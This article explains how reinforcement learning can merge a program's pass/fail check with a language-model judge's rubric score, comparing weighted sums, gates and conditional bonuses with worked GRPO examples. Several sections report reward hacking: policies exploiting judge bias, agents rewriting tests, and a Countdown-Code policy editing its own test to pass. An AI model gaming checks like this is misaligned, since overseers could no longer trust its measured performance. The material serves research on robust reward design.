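# Combining a pass/fail check with a judge's score in reinforcement learning: gates, weighted sums and check-first orderings

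## Checkers, judges and how a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A short program can supply the reward for an arithmetic problem with a known solution. No such program exists for medical advice or an essay, so developers often have another language model grade the answers.

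Many tasks fall between these cases, because a program can check part of the answer but a reader has to judge the rest. Training still needs one number per answer, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the two signals, and that rule affects what the policy learns. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* that each update changes the answers collected in the next round of training, so a scoring error can carry into later learning.

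### A revenue question

Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested a data-analysis agent at a large online marketplace. One question asked how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In a representative run, the agent's headline figures came within about 0.3% of a finance expert's reference answer, but the agent did not use the prescribed table. It also didn't split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, and it skipped the expected checks on what drove the change, so its answer could not explain why revenue had changed. Over 30 runs on finance questions with the stronger of two model configurations, the agent relied on a non-prescribed table in 15 and skipped the decomposition in 27.

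A program called a checker can determine whether a numerical answer is right. It finds the final figure in the answer, compares it with the reference and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The comparison needs some tolerance for rounding. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) allowed a relative error of 2% or 3% on 153 numerical data-analysis tasks. For coding tasks, the checker usually runs tests.

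Grading the choice of method and the quality of the explanation requires a judge. The judge is a language model that grades the answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer does. Its score here runs from 0 to 1.

Some developers avoid combining a check with a judge by assigning each task to one or the other. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a conversational data-analysis system, uses an execution check for queries with verifiable results and a judge for open-ended analysis. This works when each task needs only one kind of grading, but the revenue question needs both on the same answer.

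### How a rubric becomes a score

The standard recipe comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria, each with a weight. The judge then marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = (v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₖcₖ) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)

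Here c is the judge's mark on a criterion and v is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set v to 1.0 for "essential" criteria, 0.7 for "important" ones, 0.3 for "optional" ones and 0.9 for pitfalls the answer should avoid.

Suppose the rubric for the revenue question has two essential criteria (prescribed table, decomposition), one important criterion (driver checks) and one optional criterion (the answer states its date range). The weights add up to 3.0, and an answer that meets every criterion except the driver checks scores 2.3/3.0, or about 0.77. The run that Kolli and colleagues describe would score 0.1 if it stated its date range, and 0 otherwise.

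Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. This did better overall than the fixed weights, though the score is harder to explain. On 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, a policy trained on ratings made without a rubric scored 23.9%. A policy trained on rubric-guided ratings scored 35.9%, or 32.0% when the model writing the rubrics had no reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the main evaluations, so part of the gain may come from fitting that grader.

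The line between checkers and judges is not always sharp. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, requires rubric authors to run the complete analysis in code before they finalise a rubric, so its accuracy criteria are based on computed numbers. Gunjal and colleagues note that a rubric with a single criterion that a program can test is an ordinary pass/fail reward.

### From rewards to an update

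GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common algorithm for updating the policy from these rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics. PPO, an older method, compares each answer's reward with a prediction from a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO compares the answers' rewards with each other instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

It starts by sampling several answers to the same prompt from the current policy. These answers form the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16. After each answer has its reward r, GRPO computes the answer's advantage:

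Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and the standard deviation are calculated over the group's rewards. An answer's advantage is positive if its reward is above the group's mean and negative if it is below. If four answers have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. *OR Else* (2026) points out that implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero and use different conventions for the standard deviation. If the variance formula divides by three instead of four, the advantages in this example shrink to about ±0.87.

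Every token (word fragment) in an answer then receives that answer's advantage, and GRPO adjusts the policy to increase this quantity for each token:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage therefore increases the objective only until the ratio reaches 1 + ε, and lowering the probability of one with a negative advantage increases it only until the ratio reaches 1 − ε. GRPO averages over tokens and answers, then subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the policy's starting point.

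The line for the advantage matters most for the merging problem. Adding 10 to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean also rises by 10. A merging rule therefore affects training only through the differences it creates between the rewards for answers to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation then stretches or shrinks those differences, which has side effects. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods used because each answer's advantage depends on the other answers in the group.

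### Why the check is not enough

A pass/fail check often gives every answer to a prompt the same reward. If all four answers fail, or all four pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that this skews training towards easy, cleanly checkable problems and wastes the hardest ones. *Sports Agent* discards such groups and samples again, so it spends compute on answers that it doesn't train on.

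The check also misses any error it does not test for. An agent can misread which part of the database a question is about and still run a valid query, as *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) observes. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriGraph* that an outcome reward cannot distinguish a correct answer backed by evidence from one that rests on unsupported claims. When they trained their data-analysis agent on the outcome reward alone, its overall benchmark score fell from 70.4 to 65.4, and the share of its claims that a reader could trace to evidence fell from 85% to 76%. Adding rewards for working code and valid inference steps brought the two figures to 73.7 and 88%. Their outcome reward was a judge's score, so the result is evidence against rewarding only the outcome, but weaker evidence about program checks in particular.

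A policy can exploit a checker too. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a check on observed examples rewarded the policy for listing those examples instead of finding the rule behind them, and others in which agents could rewrite the tests. Checkers also reject correct answers. Zheng and Hsu mention a benchmark whose default scorer treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different.

### Why the judge is not enough

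A judge can give different scores to four failing answers that the checker scores the same. However, the judge's scores are noisy. *Sports Agent* runs its judge three times on each attempt and uses the fraction of favourable verdicts as the reward. Repetition reduces random error but does little about consistent bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, where the bias might favour long answers or flattery. Training can raise the measured reward by increasing the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls, which is called reward hacking.

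Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a training judge gives credit that other judges reject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had a panel of three frontier models grade the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they computed the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, and the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The strong judge also gave false credit, but the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

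The panel's scores are not ground truth either, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. One grader being more generous than the other is unlikely to explain the growing gap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks the same kind of gap, notes that a fixed bias shifts a judge's curve by a constant, so it cannot make one curve rise while the other falls.

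The most common error that Mahmoud and colleagues found, about a third of all cases, was giving credit for a compound criterion when the answer met only one part. On the revenue question, an answer that gives only the projects would get full marks for "computes projects and revenue per project". A better judge also does not fix a poor rubric. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. The trained model had improved mostly in completeness, but its factual correctness and conciseness had declined.

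### Four answers and three rules

A group of four answers is enough to compare the merging rules. The table describes each one as a response to the revenue question, and its last two columns give the GRPO advantages from training on one signal alone.

| Answer | What it might look like | Check | Judge | Advantage, check alone | Advantage, judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right figure, sound method, clear explanation | 1 | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.14 |
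| B | Right figure, decomposition missing | 1 | 0.4 | +1.00 | −0.61 |
| C | Sound method, wrong date range, wrong figure | 0 | 0.8 | −1.00 | +0.79 |
| D | Wrong figure, poor method | 0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.31 |

Training on the check alone does not favour A over B. If the judge's score is the only reward, training pushes the policy away from B and towards C, even though B's revenue figure is right and C's is wrong.

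The four answers make six pairs, and the two signals conflict in only one of them. A is at least as good as every other answer on both signals, and every other answer is at least as good as D. A sensible merging rule might leave one of these five pairs tied, but it will not reverse any of them. In the sixth pair, B passes the check and C fails it, but the judge scores C higher, so sensible rules can rank these two answers in opposite orders.

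The weighted sum adds the signals, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

reward = w × check + (1 − w) × judge score

*DeepAnalyze* (2025), a data-science model trained with GRPO, uses this form with w = ½ on tasks that have a reference answer.

The gate multiplies them:

reward = check × judge score

The check-first ordering places every passing answer above every failing one and uses the judge only to rank answers with the same check result:

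reward = check + β × (2s − 1), with β below ½

Here s is the judge's score, rescaled so that among answers with the same check result, the lowest-scoring gets 0 and the highest-scoring gets 1. The formula simplifies the one Tao and colleagues use, which allows a different β for passes and fails.

Several experiments that test these rules don't use a rubric judge. Tao and colleagues use a reward model, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and returns a single unbounded score. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the check by the output of a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the policy's answers from human ones. Other experiments pair correctness with a simple rule about length or format, as *GDPO* (2026) does with a format reward on tool-calling tasks. The arithmetic of merging is the same whatever produces the second number, so findings about arithmetic should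 carry over to rubric judges, but findings about robustness may not. A length rule is exact, and in one of the tasks in *Right in the Right Way* the discriminator could easily spot solutions that cheated the check. A rubric judge that gives full credit for half-met criteria is much easier to exploit, so a combining rule that works well with these substitutes could do worse with such a judge.

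## Weighted sums and when a failing answer can outscore a passing one

In the weighted sum w × check + (1 − w) × judge score, a pass adds w to the reward and a full point of judge score adds 1 − w, so passing the check is worth w/(1 − w) points of judge score. At w = 0.2 a pass is worth 0.25 points, so a failing answer outscores a passing one if its judge score is more than 0.25 higher. At w = 0.5 a pass is worth one point, which is the judge's whole range. A pass is worth the same amount on every prompt, whether the check tests the one figure the user asked for or a word limit that hardly matters.

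### The reversal condition

Suppose a passing answer has judge score s₁ and a failing answer has judge score s₂. Their rewards are w + (1 − w)s₁ and (1 − w)s₂, so the failing answer ranks higher when

(1 − w) × (s₂ − s₁) > w

Rearranging the condition shows that a reversal occurs only when the judge gap, s₂ − s₁, is above w/(1 − w), or equivalently when w is below gap/(1 + gap). Judge scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 and no reversal is possible once w reaches 0.5. At 0.5, a failing answer with a judge score of 1 still ties with a passing answer with a judge score of 0, but at any higher weight every passing answer outranks every failing one.

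| Weight on the check (w) | Judge gap at which a failing answer draws level |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |

A judge that uses only part of its scale makes reversals harder. If its scores always fall between 0.4 and 0.9, the largest gap is 0.5 and any w above one third is safe. A reward model's score has no upper limit, so no weight below 1 is safe until the developer rescales the score. Tao and colleagues rescale it when they test plain blends of a check and a reward model alongside their own rule.

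In the revenue example, the judge scores the wrong answer C 0.4 higher than the right answer B, so their ranking reverses at w = 0.4/1.4, or about 0.286. The table shows the group at values of w below and above that point.

| Answer | Check | Judge | Reward, w = 0.2 | Advantage, w = 0.2 | Reward, w = 0.5 | Advantage, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | +1.32 | 0.95 | +1.29 |
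| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.15 | 0.70 | +0.51 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | +0.29 | 0.40 | −0.43 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | −1.47 | 0.10 | −1.37 |

At w = 0.2, GRPO makes the wrong answer C more likely and the right answer B less likely. At w = 0.5 it does the opposite.

Training can still encourage C when B scores higher, because the sign of C's advantage depends on the mean reward of the whole group, which is not part of the reversal condition. At w = 0.3, the rewards are 0.58 for B and 0.56 for C. Both are above the group's mean of 0.5525, so both answers have positive advantages. C's advantage turns negative only when w rises above about 0.31.

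### When the check is one item on a rubric

A developer can end up with a low w without choosing one. This usually happens when they add the program's check to the rubric as one more criterion and average all the criteria. If the rubric has k equally weighted criteria and a program tests one of them, then w = 1/k. With ten criteria, w is 0.1, and a failing answer ties with a passing one when its judge score is about 0.11 higher, which is one of the nine remaining criteria. It outscores the passing answer if it meets two more criteria. These counts are the same for any k, but a longer rubric gives a failing answer more chances to gain the two extra criteria.

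Listing the check as an essential criterion in a rubric may not stop a failing answer from outscoring a passing one. The weights in the revenue rubric added up to 3.0. Adding "gives the correct revenue figure" as another essential criterion brings the total to 4.0, so the check gets a weight of 0.25, which is below the 0.286 at which B and C would tie. With the judge scores in the table, C, which fails the check, would get 0.60, and B, which passes, would get 0.55.

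Dilution is milder when programs can test several criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sends each criterion to either a program or a judge. In its grading model's training data, examples average 3.2 criteria, and programs handle about 61% of all criteria. With equal weights, program checks would carry more than half of the total weight, though a single check on the final answer would still carry only about a third.

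Another remedy is to average each part separately before applying the weights. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, do this with two sets of criteria. The global set covers criteria such as safety, factuality and formatting and applies to every prompt, while the other set is specific to each prompt. They divide each set's score by that set's total weight, then multiply the global part by 0.3 and the specific part by 0.7. The global part therefore keeps its weight of 0.3 whether the prompt has five specific criteria or twenty.

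A language model judges both parts of the reward in *QUBRIC*, so the results are not direct evidence about program checks, but they show how a small weight can matter. On a shopping assistant, the main helpfulness score was 67.2 with no global part, 68.7 with a global weight of 0.1, and 68.3 with 0.3. It fell to 65.9 at 0.5 and to 57.4 when the global criteria were the whole reward. The helpfulness score misses some of the benefit of the global part. In a separate comparison, the model trained without it repeated a product recommendation in 13.2% of cases and invented product identifiers in 29.5%, against 1.6% and 7.7% for the model trained with both parts. The starting model already met the global criteria on many prompts, which may be why a modest weight was enough to maintain that behaviour. A check that the policy usually fails might need a larger weight.

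### Weights in practice

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about images such as charts, documents and diagrams. Their reward splits the weight evenly:

reward = 0.5 × answer + 0.5 × rubric score

The answer term is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, as judged by a language model rather than a program. The rubric has about seven criteria per example, covering visual facts, reasoning steps and instructions. If the answer were just another criterion of equal weight, it would count for about an eighth of the score. Instead its weight is 0.5, so a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one.

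However, a veto can again let a wrong answer outscore a correct one. Some criteria describe pitfalls, such as a likely hallucination, and an answer that falls into one loses both its answer credit and its rubric credit. A correct answer with a confirmed pitfall therefore scores below any wrong answer that avoids the pitfalls and earns some rubric credit. This may be sensible when the model misread the chart and reached the right answer by luck. But if the judge reports even one pitfall by mistake, a correct answer can lose all its credit.

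Training on the answer alone averaged 66.25 across four general and academic benchmarks, and the blend averaged 67.74. A more elaborate version, which standardises each criterion separately and credits only the part of the response leading up to the supporting sentence, averaged 68.04. The answer-only model beat that version on some benchmarks, including one for chart reasoning. The runs also used different batch sizes (480 prompts for answer-only training, 192 for the rubric-based version), so the gain can't be attributed to the change in reward alone.

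Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, give the check less weight. They trained models on abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence, with this reward:

reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

A program scores correctness as 1 or 0 by matching the final answer or running the code. A judge reads the reasoning and scores the other two terms, coverage and direction. Coverage is the share of details in the prompt that the reasoning accounts for. Direction is 1 if the reasoning moves from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it is mixed. Correctness has a weight of one third, so a wrong answer with full marks for its reasoning gets 0.67, while a right answer with no marks for its reasoning gets 0.33.

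Accuracy still rose across four models and 11 held-out tasks, by an average of 7.4 points over the starting models and 2.7 points over GRPO with correctness alone. These scores depend only on the final answer, so they are better evidence than the measured improvements in the reasoning itself. An LLM judge scored the reasoning in evaluation as well as in training, and Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that using similar judgements for both is potentially circular.

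They also tried the judged terms one at a time on two of the models. The scores below are averages over the 11 tasks.

| Reward | Check's weight | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Correctness and coverage | 1/2 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness and direction | 1/2 | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| All three | 1/3 | 52.1 | 54.1 |

The only version that permits reversals did best on both models. The full reward also has an extra judged term, so this result doesn't show that one third is a better weight than one half. A run with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ would separate the effect of the weight from that of the extra term. The table does suggest that allowing reversals need not hurt accuracy, at least when the judged terms describe reasoning that tends to lead to right answers.

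Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, started from the other end and added a check to a judge. Their prompts ask for writing, decision support or text that follows explicit instructions. Three scores, each between 0 and 1, go into the reward:

reward = (rubric + code + α × global) / (2 + α)

A judge scores the answer against a rubric for the prompt and separately gives it a global rating for overall quality. Programs test explicit constraints, such as a word count or a required phrase, and the code score is the share of these that the answer meets. When a prompt has no such constraints, the formula omits the code term and divides by 1 + α.

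For ranking existing answers, Weng and colleagues set α to 1, which gives each score a weight of one third. During reinforcement learning, α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, and the code score's weight rises from one third to one half. They reason that early answers differ a lot in overall quality, which makes the global rating useful, and that later answers differ more in whether they meet specific requirements. They did not compare this schedule with others.

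A weight of one half does not rule out reversals here, because the code score is a fraction rather than a pass or fail. If a prompt has two constraints, an answer that misses one loses only 0.25 of reward at the end of training, and a rubric score more than 0.5 higher outweighs that loss. Two constraints is typical, since the instruction-following prompts had 1.8 on average.

Weng and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen. They took 100 prompts with 16 fixed answers each and scored every group ten times, with and without the code term. The reward ranked an answer that met fewer constraints above one that met more in 14.8% of cases without the code term and 3.1% with it. Some of this drop is built in, since the same programs supply the code term and count the reversals. The 14.8% is still a useful measure of how often a judge misorders answers on requirements that a program can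 test exactly. Adding the code term also made the update steadier, reducing the share of cases in which an answer's advantage changed sign between repeated scorings from 18.6% to 11.8%.

Adding code helps mainly on tasks with checkable instructions. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward ranks good answers above bad ones, it raised the overall score from 84.7 to 85.1 and the score for precise instruction following from 68.3 to 71.0. With a weaker judge, the instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 53.8. In reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, with the same prompts and training budget, adding code raised the average of three benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.9. The score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 65.7 to 69.2, and the writing score also rose, from 58.4 to 59.3.

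### Paying for failing answers

The main argument for a weighted sum is that it lets the policy learn from failing answers. In Tian and colleagues' training set, the starting model got 36% of the examples wrong in all eight attempts. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the policy would learn little from these examples at first. The rubric term lets it learn from a failed attempt in which it read the chart correctly but made a mistake in the last step. We can't tell from the benchmark averages how much of the gain came from these examples.

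This matters more when groups are small. Salimi and colleagues sampled only four answers per prompt. If the policy passes a check 20% of the time, about 41% of groups of four contain no passing answer. Such a group would almost never occur with the 64 answers per question used in *DeepSeekMath*.

A weighted sum is also easy to explain and adjust. One weight sets how much a pass adds to the reward, and the developer can change it during training, as Weng and colleagues do indirectly through α. *GDPO* varied the weight to examine whether the policy responds in proportion to it.

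The objection is that the sum also rewards fluent answers that fail the check. Yu and colleagues write that a weighted sum "treats all gains as mutually compensatory", so good marks on minor criteria can offset failure on an essential one. They add a gate to prevent this. In the revenue example, a reader might well find C more convincing than B, even though C's figure is wrong.

A larger w can prevent reversals. With a pass/fail check and a judge score between 0 and 1, any w above 0.5 ranks B over C, whatever scores the judge gives them. But a larger w also weakens the preference among passing answers. At w = 0.8, A and B have advantages of +1.11 and +0.87, compared with +1.29 and +0.51 at w = 0.5, so training pushes the policy less strongly toward the decomposition that B lacks.

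Raising w also has no effect on groups in which every answer fails. The check adds zero to every reward in such a group, so each reward is (1 − w) times the judge's score. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which contains the same factor, so w cancels. Four failing answers with judge scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether w is 0.2 or 0.9. On prompts that the policy always fails, only the judge's scores determine what it learns. This helps if the higher-scoring answers are closer to passing, and does harm if they are only better written.

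## Gates that pay for quality only when the check passes

A gate stops a high judge score from making up for a failed check. In its plain form, the reward is check × judge score, so a failing answer gets 0 and a passing answer gets its judge score. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which trains a language model to play chess, gives illegal moves the minimum reward and rewards quality only in legal moves. It argues against a weighted sum because the policy can raise its total by mastering the easy term without improving on the hard one. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same argument with a numerical example. At a judge weight of 0.5, broken output with a judge score of 0.4 still gets 0.2, and GRPO reinforces it whenever 0.2 is above the group's mean.

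The table applies the plain gate to the four answers to the revenue question. The last two columns show a variant, the conditional bonus, with its parameter λ set to 1.

| Answer | Check | Judge | Reward, plain gate | Advantage, plain gate | Reward, conditional bonus | Advantage, conditional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.55 | 1.9 | +1.27 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.20 | 1.4 | +0.68 |
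| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | −0.98 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | −0.98 |

The gate ranks B above C, which is correct if the revenue figure matters most. But it also discards the judge's scores for C and D, so training discourages C's sound method as much as D's poor one.

B has the right figure, but the plain gate barely reinforces it. B's advantage is +0.20, compared with +0.51 under an equally weighted sum. It is positive only because B's reward of 0.4 is above the group's mean of 0.325. If the policy had produced a second copy of A instead of D, the mean would be 0.55 and B's advantage would be −0.40, so GRPO would make a correct answer less likely.

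The judge's score has no effect when exactly one answer in a group of four passes. The rewards are then s, 0, 0 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels s, so the passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its judge score is 0.9 or 0.1. At a pass rate of 20%, about 41% of groups contain exactly one pass and another 41% contain none, so the judge's score can separate good passes from weak ones in only about 18% of groups.

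### A fixed payment for passing

The conditional bonus pays for the pass itself and then adds something for quality:

reward = check × (1 + λ × judge score)

A small λ makes the rule behave like the check alone, and a very large λ makes it behave like the plain gate, because GRPO ignores the overall scale of the rewards. Values in between clearly encourage B. With λ = 1, a passing answer can have a negative advantage only if more than half the group passes. In the group with two copies of A, B's advantage would be +0.13 instead of −0.40.

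Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* how much the fixed reward can matter. They trained two Qwen3 models on maths problems, with a program checking the final answer. Instead of a judge, they used a simple rule that rewarded one of two easily achieved properties, either a response under 200 tokens or a negative final answer. They chose the second to be useless, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table gives the share of held-out problems that each trained model solved in at least one of four attempts. Before training, this share was 0.140 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.076 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

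| Rule | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum, 0.9 on the check | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Plain gate | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Conditional bonus, λ = 1 | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

The weighted sum that puts 0.9 on the check never ranks a failing answer above a passing one, yet it collapsed in three of the four settings. Li and colleagues trace this to groups in which every answer fails. Brevity's weight cancels in those groups, so a short wrong answer beats a long one by the full margin, however small that weight is.

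The plain gate did about as badly as the sums, but for a different reason. Li and colleagues define it as the smaller of the two signals, which equals their product when both are 0 or 1. When the second signal is brevity, the gate gives no reward for a correct answer over 200 tokens, so most correct answers get no more reward than wrong ones. The untrained models gave short, correct answers less than 1% of the time. A bare guess is short and occasionally right, and both models ended up giving answers of about nine tokens with no working.

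With the conditional bonus, the models kept solving problems, and their solutions were 33% and 44% shorter than with training on the check alone. The larger model produced short, correct responses 33% of the time, compared with 21% under the plain gate, which rewards only such responses. The pattern held for programming tasks with a reward for speed. The smaller model solved 35.5% of problems with the conditional bonus and 9.6% with the equal sum, which had led it to write fast, wrong programs.

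These second signals are cruder than a rubric judge. If a judge gives most correct answers at least 0.4, the plain gate still gives a substantial reward for passing, so the collapse should be less severe. But a strict rubric that gives many correct answers 0 would recreate the conditions of this experiment.

*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) uses a conditional bonus for mathematical proofs. A correct proof earns 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its reasoning, which corresponds to λ = ⅔. The judge rates reasoning from 1 to 5, and ratings of 4 and 5 both earn the full bonus. A rating of 1 still earns a quarter of the bonus, so a correct proof earns at least 0.7, and the quality of its reasoning can change the reward by at most 0.3.

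### When the judge can cancel a pass

An answer that passes the check by cheating also gets the fixed reward. Under the plain gate, a judge score near 0 removes the reward for passing, which is useful when the judge can spot the cheating.

The best evidence for this comes from VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*. VARL trains the policy and the discriminator together, starting from copies of the same model, and multiplies the check's result by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the answer. The discriminator keeps training as the policy changes, so a trick that becomes common in the policy's answers also becomes easier to recognise. The discriminator's score affects the reward only for answers that pass, so it can train on those alone.

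The expected reward is then the pass rate multiplied by a measure of how human the passing answers look, with no weight to tune. *Right in the Right Way* points out that this works only if the score stays positive. If it can be negative, passing more often can lower the expected reward. A reward model's unbounded score therefore needs rescaling before it goes into a gate.

The first task was fixing bugs in Python programs. The check ran unit tests, and the human examples were programmers' own fixes, which usually change only a few tokens. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. Training on the unit tests alone reached about the same accuracy, but that model rewrote whole programs despite an instruction not to. A policy trained only on the discriminator's score made small edits but did not become more accurate.

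Replacing the product with a sum (check + discriminator score) made little difference here. The two signals mostly agree on this task. An edit close to the original program looks more human, and the discriminator rewards it under either rule.

The rule mattered much more on Countdown-Code, a task with a deliberately exploitable check. The policy must combine three or four integers to reach a target number. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. The training reward depends on whether the returned solution passes the returned test, so the policy can pass by editing the test. A separate, untouched test measures whether it solved the puzzle.

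Training on the check alone taught the policy to edit the test. Cheating stayed above 96% even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, at every penalty strength tried. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with about 1% cheating, even though a tenth of its example solutions cheated. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

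Performance was much worse with the sum. An edited test earns 1 from the check even if the discriminator gives it 0, while an honest attempt that misses the target earns at most 1. A policy that solves few puzzles can therefore earn reward more reliably by cheating. The product gives both attempts close to zero and rewards only honest solutions. A conditional bonus would have the same weakness as the sum, because it also gives 1 to a cheating answer with a discriminator score of 0. *Right in the Right Way* tested only the sum and the product.

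The two experiments favour different gates. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the check was reliable and the second signal was easy to exploit, and the fixed reward protected the check. In Countdown-Code, the check was the exploitable signal, and multiplication let a low discriminator score cancel the reward for a pass. The revenue checker is closer to Li and colleagues' case because the policy cannot edit the reference figure, so a conditional bonus seems the better fit.

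VARL's third task was story writing, where the "check" was a language model that decided whether a story was better than a human-written one. The win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on this check alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The discriminator had to be given short descriptions of the stories instead of the full text. With the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's story lengths swung during training.

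### Products and chains of several parts

A gate can have more than two factors. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained a model to answer questions about images. The model first decides whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning, then reasons if necessary and answers. The main part of the reward, with 90% of the weight, is a product:

decision × reasoning × answer

The decision scores 1 if it matches a label for the question's difficulty. A judge marks the reasoning yes or no on logic, factual support and agreement with the answer, and the reasoning score is the average of the three marks. The remaining 10% of the reward is for format.

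Shu and colleagues compared the product with the plain average of the three parts on MathVision (maths problems with images), LogicVista (visual logic) and MMMU (college-level questions in many subjects).

| Combination | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

A model trained on the answer reward alone scored 47.3 on MathVision and 61.4 on LogicVista, so the extra signals helped when multiplied and slightly hurt when averaged. The average gives the answer a weight of only one third. Salimi and colleagues' abductive reasoning reward does the same but still beat training on correctness alone, so averaging does not always hurt. The results may differ because of how closely the judged parts track correctness.

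The product also lets the judge cancel the credit for a right answer. If the model correctly answers a question labelled as hard but skips the reasoning, the product is zero. Shu and colleagues intend this to guard against lucky guesses. The veto in *V-Rubrics* has a similar effect within a sum, and both depend on the judge or label being right.

Every extra factor that can be 0 makes rewarded answers rarer. Suppose the policy answers correctly 20% of the time and half of those correct answers get a 0 on another factor. Then only 10% of its answers get a reward, and the share of groups of four answers with no reward rises from 41% to 66%.

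Yes/no marks seem to work better than continuous scores in this kind of product. When Shu and colleagues replaced the judge's yes/no marks with scores between 0 and 1, results fell from 49.6 to 47.5 on MathVision, from 63.8 to 59.4 on LogicVista and from 66.1 to 62.8 on MMMU. They attribute the drop to noise, since a judge can't reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8, and GRPO-style training is sensitive to such differences.

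Multiplication can also help when neither signal is a pass/fail check. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that multiplying a quality score by a diversity score beat adding them on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, and did about as well on two others. Multiplying also avoided the need to choose a weight or put the two scores on the same scale.

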